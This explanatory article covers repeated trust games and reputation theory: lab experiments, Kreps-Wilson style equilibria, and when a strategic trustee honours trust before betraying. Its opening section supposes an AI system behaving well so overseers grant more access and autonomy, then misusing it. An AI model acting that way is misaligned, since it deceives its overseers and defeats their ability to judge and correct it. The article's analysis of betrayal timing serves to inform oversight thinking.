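# What repeated trust games show about building trust in order to betray it

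## What is a repeated trust game, and what counts as building trust in order to betray it?

In a trust game, one player, the investor, decides whether or how much to rely on another, the trustee. The trustee then either honours that trust or betrays it (also called defecting) by taking the gain at the investor's expense. In a repeated trust game, this exchange happens many times, so a trustee's conduct in one round can affect how much investors rely on that trustee in the next. Economists have run such games with paid volunteers since the 1980s.

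A trustee builds trust in order to betray it only if they honour trust early on to gain more of it and intend to exploit it later. Some betrayals are not planned this way. The question arises for AI because an overseer, a person or organisation that decides how much access and autonomy an AI system gets, may give a system more of both after it has behaved well for a while. A system that would misuse its access whenever it would benefit from doing so would then have a reason to behave well first, and its record could look just like a safe system's until the misuse began.

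### One investment between strangers

Most later work builds on a game that each pair of players played only once. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) gave each player $10. The investor could send any part of this to an anonymous trustee, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Neither the players' partners nor the experimenters could learn who had made which choice. Players could not earn a reputation, hold each other to a contract or threaten punishment.

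Suppose both players care only about their own money, and both know this. The trustee moves last and keeps everything, because returning any money would leave the trustee with less. The investor foresees this and sends nothing, so each player ends with $10. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last decision back to the first, backward induction. If the investor had sent the full $10, the pair would have had $40 to share instead of $20.

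In practice, 30 of the 32 investors sent money, and five sent all they had, according to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the study in EconPort's online handbook. The average investor sent $5.16 and the average trustee returned $4.66, so trusting a stranger lost the investor about 50 cents on average. *Gender and Culture* (Croson and Buchan, 1999) gives the same averages. But of the 28 trustees whose investor had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent.

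Whether investors make money on average varies from one experiment to the next. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that investors also lost money in many replications. But when Croson and Buchan ran the game with 186 students in the United States, China, Japan and Korea, investors sent about two-thirds of their money and got back roughly one and a half times what they had sent. Their design included a communication treatment, which they think likely explains why their American investors sent more than those in the original experiment. The differences among trustees matter more for what follows, because some honour trust even when they have no future dealings to protect, others do not, and an investor cannot tell in advance which kind they are facing.

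Berg and colleagues also had a second group read a summary of the first 32 pairs' choices before making their own. Investors in this group sent $5.36 on average, hardly more than in the first group, while the average return rose to $6.46. The summary described other people's choices, whereas an investor in a repeated game sees the record of the trustee they are deciding whether to trust.

### Three repeated games

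The simplest repeated design is a lending game, which Camerer and Weigelt (1988) ran in the laboratory for *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. The trustee is a borrower who meets eight lenders, one after another. Each lender knows the outcome of every earlier round before deciding whether to lend. A borrower who gets a loan either repays it or defaults.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs from one group of sessions in francs, an experimental currency. A lender earned 10 for refusing a loan and 40 for a loan that the borrower repaid, and lost 100 on a default. Two-thirds of borrowers earned 10 without a loan, 60 for repaying and 150 for defaulting. The other third had different payoffs, which made repaying their best choice. Lenders knew these proportions but could not see which kind of borrower they faced. If *q* is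 the chance of repayment, lending has a higher expected payoff than refusing when 40*q* − 100(1 − *q*) is more than 10, which requires *q* to be above 11/14, or about 79%.

Unlike a lender, who must lend everything or nothing, the investor in the ten-round investment game can show different degrees of trust by choosing how much to send. The same two people play together in every round. King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, had 48 pairs play this game while scanning both players' brains. Each round, the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee chose how to divide the result. Koshelev, Lohrenz and colleagues (2010), in *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification*, used the same game and summarized each round with two numbers, the share the investor sent and the share the trustee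 returned. No trustees are paid to be honest in this game, so any honesty comes from the players themselves.

In the sender-receiver game, trusting means believing a message, and no money passes between the players. A computer draws 0 or 1. The sender, who is the trustee here, sees the draw and reports it to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then names any number from 0 to 1 and loses the square of its distance from the correct number, so the receiver does best by giving their real estimate. For example, a receiver who hears "1" and answers 0.9 thinks the message has a 90% chance of being true. The receiver learns the correct number at the end of each round and so discovers any lie immediately. Some senders are computer programs that always report the draw correctly, and the rest are people who gain from the receiver's mistakes. Experimenters can also make one round, the key round,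 count several times as much as the others, which gives a dishonest sender an obvious reason to wait until then to tell the first lie.

### Types, reputation and the last round

A type is a trustee's lasting private characteristic. The lending game has two types of borrower. Honest borrowers prefer to repay, while strategic borrowers repay only when doing so earns them more over the whole interaction. A trustee's reputation is the probability investors assign to the trustee being honest, given the record so far. Because reputation is a belief held by investors, a strategic trustee can have an excellent one.

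Bayes' rule is the formula for revising such a belief when new evidence comes in. Take 60 borrowers, of whom 20 are honest and 40 strategic, so that a borrower with no record has a reputation of 33%. Suppose all the honest ones repay the first loan and so do 30 of the strategic ones. That makes 50 repayments, 20 of them from honest borrowers, and a borrower who has repaid once now has a reputation of 20/50, or 40%. In symbols, if the old reputation is *p* and a strategic borrower repays with probability *s*, then

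new reputation = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

How much the lender learns from a repayment depends on *s*. If only 10 of the strategic borrowers had repaid, one repayment would have raised the reputation to 67%. If all 40 had repaid, it would have stayed at 33%, and the lender would have learned nothing even from a perfect record. If honest borrowers never default, a single default lowers the reputation to zero.

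The horizon is the number of rounds that the players know or believe are left. It matters because a known last round gives backward induction a place to start. Suppose everybody is certain that the borrower is strategic. In round eight the borrower has no later loans to protect and would default, so the eighth lender refuses. The borrower therefore knows in round seven that repaying won't bring a loan in round eight, and would default then too, so the seventh lender also refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody lends at all. The borrower ends up with 80 francs, instead of the 480 that eight repaid loans would have brought.

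The chain depends on that certainty. Once lenders think the borrower may be honest, a strategic borrower can gain by repaying in early rounds to seem honest. Experimenters who want to study reputation therefore either plant some honest borrowers or rely on players' own doubts about each other.

### Four routes to the same betrayal

A trustee in the ten-round investment game might return half of every transfer for six rounds and nothing in the seventh. The repayments would look the same under four different explanations. The trustee may have planned this from the start and repaid well only to draw larger transfers. The trustee may have been content to keep repaying until the incentive changed, for example on hearing that the game would stop early. The trustee may have been retaliating because the investor cut the transfer in round six, right after a generous repayment. Or the trustee may have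 pressed the wrong key.

A trustee has built trust in order to betray it only if they foresaw a profitable moment to betray and behaved well in order to reach it. Planned betrayal is hard to separate from a response to a changed incentive, since a strategic trustee is capable of both. The distinction may hardly matter to an investor deciding whether to continue, because both suggest that the trustee is the type to betray when it is profitable. A betrayal made in error gives little reason to expect another, and an investor who leaves an honest trustee over a mistake loses a good partner.

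An investor needs to see both the trustee's choice and its result to recognize an error. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game in which an investor can end up with nothing whether or not the trustee betrays. A trustee who betrays takes $14 and leaves the investor with nothing. A trustee who keeps faith takes $10 and rolls a die, and the investor gets nothing if it shows a one and $12 otherwise. If half of all trustees keep faith, one in seven of the investors who end up with nothing were unlucky rather than betrayed.

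When the trustee's choice stays hidden, the other player has to interpret a bad outcome using the trustee's earlier record. Schmidt gives the example of a creditor whose cheque has not arrived. The debtor may never have meant to pay, but may also have forgotten, or the post may have lost the cheque. His model adds a small probability that chance replaces a player's intended move with a random one. Suppose this happens one time in ten, so that an honest borrower's repayment fails one time in twenty, and suppose a strategic borrower means to repay half the time. A single default then lowers a borrower's reputation, the probability that they are honest, from 95% to about 66%, or from 33% to about 5%. With these numbers, it makes sense to send the reliable debtor a reminder and the doubtful one a debt collector. But a strategic trustee with a long good record can also get away with a betrayal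 that looks like an accident.

Some cuts in a trustee's repayment are retaliation, and distinguishing them from betrayal requires looking at the investor's moves as well. King-Casas and colleagues measured how generously each investor had responded to the trustee's last change in repayment by subtracting that change from the investor's own next change. A positive number means the investor was more generous than strict tit-for-tat would require. This measure correlated at 0.56 with the trustee's following change in repayment, so trustees tended to return less after an investor had treated them worse than they had treated the investor. A correlation of that size still leaves many cuts that provocation doesn't explain.

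A plan to betray is hardest to distinguish from a response to changed incentives. An experiment in *Repetition and Reputation* (Bohnet and Huck, 2004) comes close to separating the two but doesn't fully succeed. Trustees could honour trust, which paid the trustee 40 cents and the investor 80, or exploit it, which paid the trustee 90 and the investor 30. If the investor stayed out, the trustee got 10 cents and the investor 50. One group played ten rounds with a fixed partner, then ten with randomly changing strangers who knew nothing of their past play. Trustees honoured trust 61% of the time with partners but 28% of the time with strangers, where a good reputation no longer earned them anything. Among trustees who played with strangers throughout, the rate also fell, from 30% to 18%, so the change of rules doesn't explain the first group's whole decline, but it seems to explain most of it.

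The fall looks like a response to incentives, but all the players knew from the start that there would be two blocks of ten rounds, so a trustee could have planned in round one to stop being kind in round eleven. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to change the incentive without warning, because nobody can behave well in order to exploit an opportunity they don't expect. To look for such planning, an experimenter could announce a tempting round in advance, move it from one game to the next, and see whether first betrayals move with it. Both tests take many games, so someone with only a single record of one trustee can't run either.

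Bohnet and Huck's data suggest that a trustee's record predicts later behaviour better when the trustee had little to gain from a good reputation. This was the position of trustees who faced strangers from the start. Among them, a rate of honouring trust that was ten percentage points higher in the first ten rounds went with a rate about five points higher in the second ten. Among trustees who first played with a fixed partner, the early rate had almost no relation to what they did after the partnership ended.

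## Why would an untrustworthy player keep faith at first?

A strategic trustee who honours trust in an early round gives up the gain from betrayal in the hope that investors will trust again in later rounds. Backward induction rules this out when everybody knows that the trustee is strategic and which round is the last. But even a small chance that the trustee is honest can make it worthwhile for a strategic trustee to honour trust early on, and investors can then profit from trusting a trustee who is probably only pretending to be honest.

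Economists worked this out in 1982, starting from a puzzle set by Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of many towns, one at a time. The store would like a reputation for starting price wars, because that would keep competitors out. But a price war in the last town would lose money and deter nobody, so by backward induction the store never fights and every competitor enters. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability that the store profits from price wars. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, added a small probability that the store follows a fixed rule of always fighting. In both models, an ordinary store may fight early competitors at a loss, so most of them stay away.

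### How a small doubt stops the unravelling

The same reasoning applies to trust. In this example, one trustee meets eight investors, a new one each round, and each investor sees everything that happened in earlier rounds. An investor gets 1 if the trustee honours trust, −1 if the trustee betrays it, and 0 for refusing to trust. The trustee gets 0.6 for honouring trust, 1 for betraying it, and 0 if the investor refuses. One in ten trustees is honest and always honours trust. The other nine are strategic, and everyone knows these proportions.

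Kreps and Wilson look for a sequential equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which every player does best at every point in the game and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule where it applies. The requirement to do best at every point rules out bluffs. For example, a sensible competitor would ignore a chain store's vow to fight every entrant, even if the vow was meant to deter everyone, because the store would not want to keep it in the last town.

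A strategic trustee betrays in round eight, so the eighth investor's trust is honored only if the trustee is honest. If the trustee's reputation, meaning the probability the investor assigns to the trustee being honest, is *p*, trusting earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/2.

If the reputation is below 1/2 in round seven, the strategic trustee can't honour for certain in equilibrium. Both types would then honour, so the eighth investor would learn nothing and refuse, and the strategic trustee would have given up 0.4 for no return. It can't betray for certain either, because honouring would then prove honesty and the eighth investor would trust, so a strategic trustee could honour and collect 0.6 and then 1 instead of a single 1. It must therefore randomize, with exactly the probability that makes honouring in round seven lift the reputation to 1/2, where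 the eighth investor is indifferent.

In the formula for updating a reputation, *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*), the denominator is the overall chance that the trustee honours, counting both types. The updated reputation equals 1/2 when that chance is 2*p*. The seventh investor gains by trusting if the chance exceeds 1/2, so a reputation above 1/4 is enough. This threshold is lower than the eighth investor's because some strategic trustees will honour too.

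Each further step back halves the requirement again. With *n* rounds left, counting the current one,

investor's threshold = (1/2)ⁿ.

A strategic trustee whose reputation already meets the next investor's threshold honours for certain. One whose reputation falls short honours with probability

*s* = (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × *p* / (1 − *p*),

which is just enough to bring a trustee who honours up to that threshold.

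The 1/2 arises because this investor stands to win as much as to lose. In Camerer and Weigelt's lending game, a lender needs a 79% chance of repayment to make a loan, so the threshold shrinks by only about a fifth with each extra round. If a third of borrowers are honest, then by the same calculation strategic borrowers always repay in rounds one to three and randomize from round four.

### The eight rounds in full

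The table gives the equilibrium for a trustee whom every investor so far has trusted and who has honoured that trust each time.

| Round | Rounds left | Investor's threshold | Reputation | Chance that the investor trusts | Chance that a strategic trustee honours | Chance that a trustee of unknown type honours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8–5 | 0.004 rising to 0.031 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
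| 5 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |

In round four, the strategic trustee's reputation of 0.10 is still above the fifth investor's threshold of 0.063, so the trustee has no need to improve it. In round five, it is below the sixth investor's threshold of 0.125, and the formula gives the trustee's probability of keeping faith as 7 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.78. The probability is 3 × 0.125/0.875, or 0.43, in round six and 1 × 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, in round seven.

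The strategic trustee cannot gain by deviating. In round seven, betraying earns 1. Honouring also earns an expected 1, made up of 0.6 now and a 0.4 chance of being trusted in round eight, when the trustee will betray and collect 1. The two choices are equal in rounds five and six for the same reason, so the trustee is willing to randomize in all three rounds. In round four, honouring earns 0.6 and leads to a position worth 1 in round five, for a total of 1.6, while betraying earns only 1. At the start of the game, the strategic trustee expects four payments of 0.6 and then 1, or 3.4 in total.

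That calculation relies on every later investor refusing once one has refused. If the sixth investor refuses, the trustee has no chance to keep faith, so the reputation stays at 0.125. The seventh investor needs a reputation of 0.25 to invest and the eighth needs 0.50, so both refuse.

The first four investors gain 1 each for certain. The fifth has an 80% chance of being treated well and expects to gain 0.6. The last three have a 50% chance and expect to gain zero whether or not they trust, so they are willing to trust 40% of the time. Together, the eight investors expect to gain 4.6. If everybody had known that the trustee was strategic, all nine players would have earned zero.

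In equilibrium, a betrayal in rounds one to four has zero probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what observers would believe after one. Kreps and Wilson assume that observers would take it as proof that the player is the ordinary type. They admit that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary, but other beliefs also support the equilibrium, provided a betrayal would hurt the player's reputation enough to deter it. They also show that their equilibrium is essentially the only one in which fighting never counts against a store's reputation for toughness.

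*Belief-dependent preferences and reputation* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2019) obtains the same thresholds and honouring probabilities for a four-round trust game, where the investor again stands to win as much as to lose. The trustee chooses before learning whether the investor trusted, and investors see the choice even if the investor didn't. A trustee can therefore keep building a reputation after an investor refuses to trust, and trust can resume.

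Milgrom and Roberts show that people needn't decide at random when to betray. In their model, each store has a private cost of fighting, drawn from a continuous range, which determines the point at which it will give in. Competitors are uncertain only because they can't see that cost. Strategic trustees could likewise differ a little in how much they gain from betrayal. The most tempted 22% would betray in round five and the less tempted later, and investors would face much the same odds as in the table.

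### What is surprising about it

After four rounds of perfect conduct, the trustee's reputation is still 10%, because strategic and honest trustees behave identically in those rounds. An observer who ignored incentives and simply counted successes would mistakenly grow more confident with every round. The first four investors are right to trust the trustee, though, because betrayal doesn't pay yet, whatever the trustee's character.

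Investors learn nothing from a trustee's conduct until some strategic trustees begin to betray. From then on, the reputation of those who still honour trust climbs quickly, peaking at 50% just before the last round, in which every strategic trustee betrays. A better reputation doesn't make later investors safer. The first investor runs no risk with a trustee whose reputation is 10%, while the eighth faces a 50% chance of betrayal by one whose reputation is 50%. The risk is also 50% in rounds six and seven, because strategic trustees become more likely to betray as reputations improve, and the two effects cancel out.

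Most betrayals come in rounds five and six, not at the very end. Of 1,000 strategic trustees, 222 betray in round five. The round-six investors refuse 467 of the remaining 778 and trust 311, of whom 178 betray. Only 36 betray in round seven and 7 in round eight, because so few get that far, which brings the total to 443. The other 557 never betray anyone because an investor refuses them first, so an observer would see most strategic trustees finish with a clean record.

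Honest trustees suffer from this too. The sixth investor refuses to trust 60% of them after five rounds of flawless behaviour, and only about 6% are trusted in all eight rounds.

The equilibrium also makes a counterintuitive prediction, which makes it easier to test. If the reward for honouring rises from 0.6 to 0.8, strategic trustees are no more likely to honour, because their probabilities depend only on what makes investors indifferent. Instead, from round six, investors trust 20% of the time rather than 40%. People seem unlikely to react this way. In laboratory lending games, *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (Ochs and Neral, 1992) found a systematic response to changes in borrowers' payoffs, but in a direction the theory doesn't predict.

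### A smaller doubt and a longer game

If only 1% of trustees are honest, strategic trustees still always honour trust in round one, but they do so with probability 0.64 in round two, and from round three investors trust only 40% of the time. The strategic trustee's expected total payoff falls from 3.4 to 1.6. Making honest trustees ten times rarer reduces the number of rounds in which strategic trustees always honour trust from four to one, because each halving of the honest share removes about one such round.

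This is why very small doubts can matter in long games. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a player is honest is enough to make an untrustworthy player certain to honour trust while more than ten rounds remain. Kreps and Wilson give the same figure for their chain store. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, a store that always fights can face at most 4 challengers if competitors put the chance of an always-fighting store at one in a thousand, 9 if they put it at one in a million and 14 if they put it at one in a billion, however many towns there are.

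If 10% of trustees are again honest but the game lasts twenty rounds instead of eight, the strategic trustee still starts to randomize when four rounds remain, which is now round 17. The extra rounds all go into the honest phase, which grows from four rounds to sixteen. An investor arriving in round 17 would see that the trustee had honoured trust in all sixteen earlier rounds, but should still put the chance of an honest type at 10%.

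Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, prove a similar result for a game in which both players can betray. In each round of a prisoners' dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, one player suspects that the other may be able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. The number of rounds in which either player defects then has an upper limit that depends on the strength of this suspicion and on the payoffs, but not on the length of the game.

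Suppose each player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. If the other player sees a 10% chance of facing a committed tit-for-tat player, the formula from Kreps and colleagues shows that an ordinary player will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain, whether the game has a hundred rounds or ten thousand. Kreps and colleagues point out that this limit is far from tight, and imitation probably lasts much longer than the formula guarantees.

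A longer horizon encourages a strategic trustee to honour trust only if the trustee cares enough about later rounds. In the trust game, a strategic trustee who valued the next round at less than 40% of the current one would betray the first investor, because the prospect of betraying the next investor wouldn't make up for the 0.4 lost by honouring. Kreps and Wilson find a similar cut-off for the chain store.

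### If investors have the wrong prior

The example assumes that investors share one correct estimate of how many trustees are honest. Suppose instead that 10% are honest, investors believe 30% are, and strategic trustees know what investors believe. Strategic trustees then always honour trust through round six, and do so with probability 0.43 in round seven. The eighth investor thinks the chance of betrayal is 50% and trusts 40% of the time, but the real chance is 79%.

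The investors as a group still gain from their mistake. Six of them now earn 1 for certain, and the average total rises from 4.6 to about 5.9. The last two take all the losses, and the eighth takes most of them. A prior that is too generous therefore mainly endangers investors who trust near the end.

Real investors may bring such beliefs with them. To reconcile their results with the theory, Camerer and Weigelt had to assume that lenders added 17 percentage points to the announced chance that a borrower was honest. They called this addition a "homemade" prior.

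A trustee whom every investor knows to be strategic could still keep faith, as long as the trustee thinks some later investor may not know. The reasoning is the same in an example from Milgrom and Roberts, where a store faces two possible competitors. Both may know that the store loses money by fighting, but the store isn't sure that the later one knows. Fighting the earlier competitor costs 0.2 and has an even chance of keeping the later one out, which is worth 1, so the store expects to gain 0.3 and would fight. The earlier competitor foresees this and stays away, even though it knows that the fight itself would lose the store money.

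The explanations so far assume that investors calculate a good deal. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) offers an account of early honesty that assumes less. In this account, investors simply learn from experience which choices have paid off, and a far-sighted trustee who realizes this behaves well to teach them to trust.

### If the end or the record is unclear

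Every turning point in the table is counted back from round eight, so both sides need to know when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. But the same result lets almost any pattern of play come close to an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could secure alone, so the theory no longer predicts when a trustee will turn to betrayal. Games with no last round have a similarly large number of equilibria.

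Investors must also see the trustee's record. If each investor met the trustee without knowing the trustee's past choices, a betrayal would have no consequences and every strategic trustee would betray. With only 10% of trustees honest, no investor would trust. Healy (2007) observes that the existing models need either an endless game or publicly known identities, and proposes that a belief that trustees tend to be alike can replace known identities. One trustee's conduct then affects the reputation of all of them, so early cooperation can survive among anonymous players.

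An imperfect record also weakens the incentive to honour trust early on, because the early rounds reveal nothing about the trustee's type. Suppose every intended repayment has a small chance of failing by accident, and strategic trustees always intend to repay in round one. Both types would then fail equally often, so an investor who saw a failure would blame chance and leave the trustee's reputation at 10%. Strategic trustees would therefore betray in round one instead, since they could do so without lowering their reputation.

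Schmidt proves that once accidents are possible in the lending game, a strategic borrower can be certain to repay only in the special case where a repayment leaves the next lender exactly indifferent. Instead of always repaying during a long early phase, strategic borrowers default occasionally from the beginning. If chance determines more than about 29% of moves, they no longer want to repay in round seven at all. Kreps and Wilson concede that they biased their results by making reputation so easy to destroy. A player has more reason to keep faith when one slip would ruin their reputation than when it could survive some betrayal.

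### If the honest type can waver

The argument works only if an honest trustee would keep faith even in round eight, the last round. If even the best trustees would betray then, the eighth investor would refuse, and the unravelling would run back to round one as before. The argument still holds if investors suspect that some otherwise honest trustees would betray late in the game. Milgrom and Roberts note that competitors could also suspect stores of fighting until some fixed number of towns remained and then giving up, and the equilibrium would look much the same. There must still be some chance that a store would never give up.

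Attanasi and colleagues derive such reliability from guilt. Their honest trustee weighs gains and losses like anybody else but dislikes disappointing an investor who expected fair treatment. In their equilibrium, investors trust only when they expect the trustee to share at least half the time, so a betrayal would always disappoint them. A trustee who feels guilt strongly enough therefore shares even in the last round.

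The model in *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) has no reliable type. Every seller gains by cheating a buyer who trusts them, and sellers differ only in how much they gain. Buyers can still trust sellers because the game has no last round. In the equilibria Pei constructs, even the least tempted seller cheats occasionally, so one bad round damages a seller's reputation without destroying it, and a more tempted seller can exploit a good reputation and then rebuild it.

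The kind of honesty that people suspect matters as much as its probability. In the prisoners' dilemma, Kreps and colleagues find that it isn't enough for one player to suspect only that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. The first player is known to be self-interested and will defect in the last round. The other then has no mutual cooperation to enjoy and defects too, so cooperation also fails in the earlier rounds. Suspecting that the other plays tit-for-tat prevents this, because a tit-for-tat player repays past cooperation with cooperation, whatever is coming next.

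Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any outcome from a long game by cleverly choosing small doubts. The analyst has to decide which doubts are realistic, and they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this".

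## What decides the moment of betrayal?

In the eight-round equilibrium, a strategic trustee starts to betray when too few rounds remain for a reputation to be worth protecting. In that game, every round has the same stake, everybody knows which round is last, and investors see the trustee's whole record. If any of these conditions changes, the timing of betrayal can depend instead on the size of the stake, how much of the record investors can see, or how strong the trustee's reputation is.

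### When stakes differ

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives. Only conduct can show that a person is reliable, so people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful help. An enemy can build credibility in the same way, by telling the truth while little is at stake, and then use it to deceive when the stake is large enough.

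An enemy waits as long as the gain from betraying now is smaller than the value of the credibility that betrayal would destroy. In the trust game of the previous section, a trustee earns 0.6 for honouring trust and 1 for betraying it. Let both payoffs grow in proportion to the stake, along with the investor's gain or loss of 1. Honouring then costs the trustee 0.4 times the stake. Suppose there are two rounds and the trustee's reputation is 60%, which is above the 50% that the last investor requires. A strategic trustee who honours trust in round one can betray in round two and collect the whole stake, so waiting pays if

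0.4 × stake in round one < stake in round two.

If the stakes are 1 and then 10, waiting earns 0.6 + 10 = 10.6 and betraying at once earns 1. If they are 10 and then 1, waiting earns 6 + 1 = 7 and betraying at once earns 10. The same trustee therefore waits in the first game but betrays at once in the second, where waiting would earn more only if the last stake were above 4.

A strategic trustee will honour even a large stake if enough rounds follow it. Honouring a stake of 10 means giving up 4. A trustee who then honoured five rounds with a stake of 1 and betrayed in the sixth would earn exactly 4 from those rounds, so honouring the large stake is the better choice only if at least seven such rounds follow.

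Good conduct in a small round also earns little trust if investors understand why the trustee is behaving well. If the stakes are again 1 and then 10, but the trustee's initial reputation is only 30%, strategic trustees honour trust in round one with probability 0.43, as they do with equal stakes. This raises the reputation of those who honour to 50%. Strategic trustees are willing to randomize between honouring and betraying only if the second investor trusts 4% of the time, because a 4% chance of gaining 10 is worth the 0.4 they give up by honouring. The second investor therefore turns away 96% of the trustees who have just behaved well, including honest ones, compared with 60% when the stakes are equal.

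An experiment based on Sobel's model tests whether people wait for the key round in this way. The model also explains the appeal of raising stakes gradually, which limits the damage an enemy can do by betraying early.

### When there is no last round

When a game has no last round, the timing of betrayal depends on the trustee's patience rather than on how many rounds remain. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of its value now. A low δ can mean that the trustee is impatient or that the relationship may soon end.

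Suppose each round's stake is 1 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%, the trustee's reputation is again 60%, and nobody trusts a trustee who has betrayed before. A trustee who always honours trust earns 1.14 a round on average. If δ is 0.9, those future earnings are worth about 10.3 today. Betraying at a stake of 10 gains only 4, so the trustee never betrays. If δ is 0.7, future earnings are worth at most 2.9, so the trustee betrays the first time the stake is 10, but until then has the same record as the trustee who never betrays. Betraying at the large stake becomes worthwhile when δ falls below about 0.78.

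Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, worked out how much a patient player can count on earning from a reputation. They start from the Stackelberg strategy, the fixed strategy the player would most like to commit to in advance. For the trustee, this is to honour trust every time, which earns 0.6 a round. If investors see any chance that the trustee is a type who always honours trust, a strategic trustee who is patient enough earns at least close to 0.6 a round in every equilibrium.

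The proof works by limiting how often investors can refuse. An investor refuses only when the chance of good treatment seems to be 50% or less. If the trustee turns out to honour in such a round, Bayes' rule at least doubles the trustee's reputation. A reputation of 10% therefore rises to at least 20%, then 40%, then 80%, and after that no investor refuses. Three refusals are the most that this trustee can face by always honouring. For a trustee who starts at one in a thousand, the most is nine. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, turns the largest possible number of refusals, *k*, into a guaranteed average payoff:

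δᵏ × (payoff when investors trust) + (1 − δᵏ) × (worst payoff).

The worst payoff here is zero. With nine refusals, the guaranteed payoff is 0.55 a round if δ is 0.99, but only 0.23 if δ is 0.9.

This calculation assumes that investors learn what the trustee would have done even when they refuse to invest, which isn't true in an ordinary trust game. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. A trustee whom nobody trusts can't demonstrate honesty, and Pei points out that the trustee's lowest equilibrium payoff in such a game is zero.

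A guaranteed payoff doesn't determine when, or whether, a trustee will betray. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) asked whether a strategic player can keep a false reputation forever. The player can if investors see every choice clearly, because a single betrayal would reveal the trustee's type and end a profitable relationship. But if investors see only results that depend partly on luck, they will almost surely learn the truth eventually, provided the reputation is for conduct the trustee wouldn't choose in a one-round game.

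A strong reputation protects a trustee from a single bad result but not from a long series of them. Suppose the investor gets a good result 90% of the time when the trustee honours trust and 50% of the time when the trustee betrays it. If a trustee with a reputation of 99.99% betrays and the result is bad, the reputation falls only to 99.95%, even if investors believe that a strategic trustee would betray every time. They mostly blame bad luck. But if the trustee keeps betraying, bad results come five times as often as they would from an honest trustee, and after about 18 rounds the reputation will typically have fallen to 50%.

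This is consistent with the guarantee for patient players. Levine and Fudenberg fix the starting reputation and consider ever more patient players, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and look ever further into the future. A strategic trustee can earn nearly the full value of a reputation before losing it, since early rounds count for more. Late investors face a different situation from early ones, and Cripps and colleagues suggest that investors may care about their place in the queue.

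### When every trustee is tempted

All these models include some reliably honest trustees, whereas in Pei's every trustee is tempted, some more than others. If honoured trust gains the investor *b* and betrayed trust costs the investor *c*, trusting breaks even when the trustee honours with probability

*c* / (*b* + *c*).

The critical frequency is the minimum chance of repayment an investor needs to make investing worthwhile. It is 1/2 when the investor stands to win as much as to lose, and 79% in Camerer and Weigelt's lending game.

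A trustee who could promise to honour trust exactly half the time, and be held to it, would earn 0.6 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, for an average of 0.8. Nobody can enforce that promise. If investors know how tempted the trustee is, the trustee can earn at most 0.6 a round in equilibrium. Pei proves that uncertainty about the temptation lets a very patient trustee earn up to

(1 − *γθ*) × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *γm*),

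where *γ* is the critical frequency, *θ* is the trustee's cost of honouring trust as a share of the payoff from betrayal, and *m* is the lowest such cost that investors think possible. Our trustee has a *θ* of 0.4. If investors think that *m* may be as low as 0.1, the maximum is 0.76. If the lowest cost they consider possible is 0.2, it is 0.71. How likely they think the least tempted type is makes no difference to this maximum, as long as the probability is positive and the trustee is patient enough. The least tempted trustee gains nothing from the uncertainty, because there is no better type to imitate.

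The trustee can earn more than 0.6 a round only by betraying repeatedly while investors keep trusting. Pei's construction makes this possible by having both types of trustee behave almost alike. In an example that fits Pei's formulas, there are two types, and reputation now means the probability that the trustee is the less tempted one. At a reputation of 50%, the less tempted type honours trust with probability 0.52 and the more tempted type with probability 0.48. The overall chance is 50%, just enough for investors to trust. Honouring trust raises the reputation to 52% and betraying lowers it to 48%, so a trustee can betray now and rebuild the reputation later.

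When the reputation reaches about 94%, the more tempted type always betrays. The less tempted type also betrays nearly half the time, so the reputation drops only to about 87%. Honouring trust instead would convince investors that they face the less tempted type, so they would stop learning and the trustee could earn nothing from later betrayals. The less tempted type is willing to accept that, but the more tempted type prefers to betray and keep investors uncertain. A trustee who betrays too often early on also loses the chance to exploit investors later.

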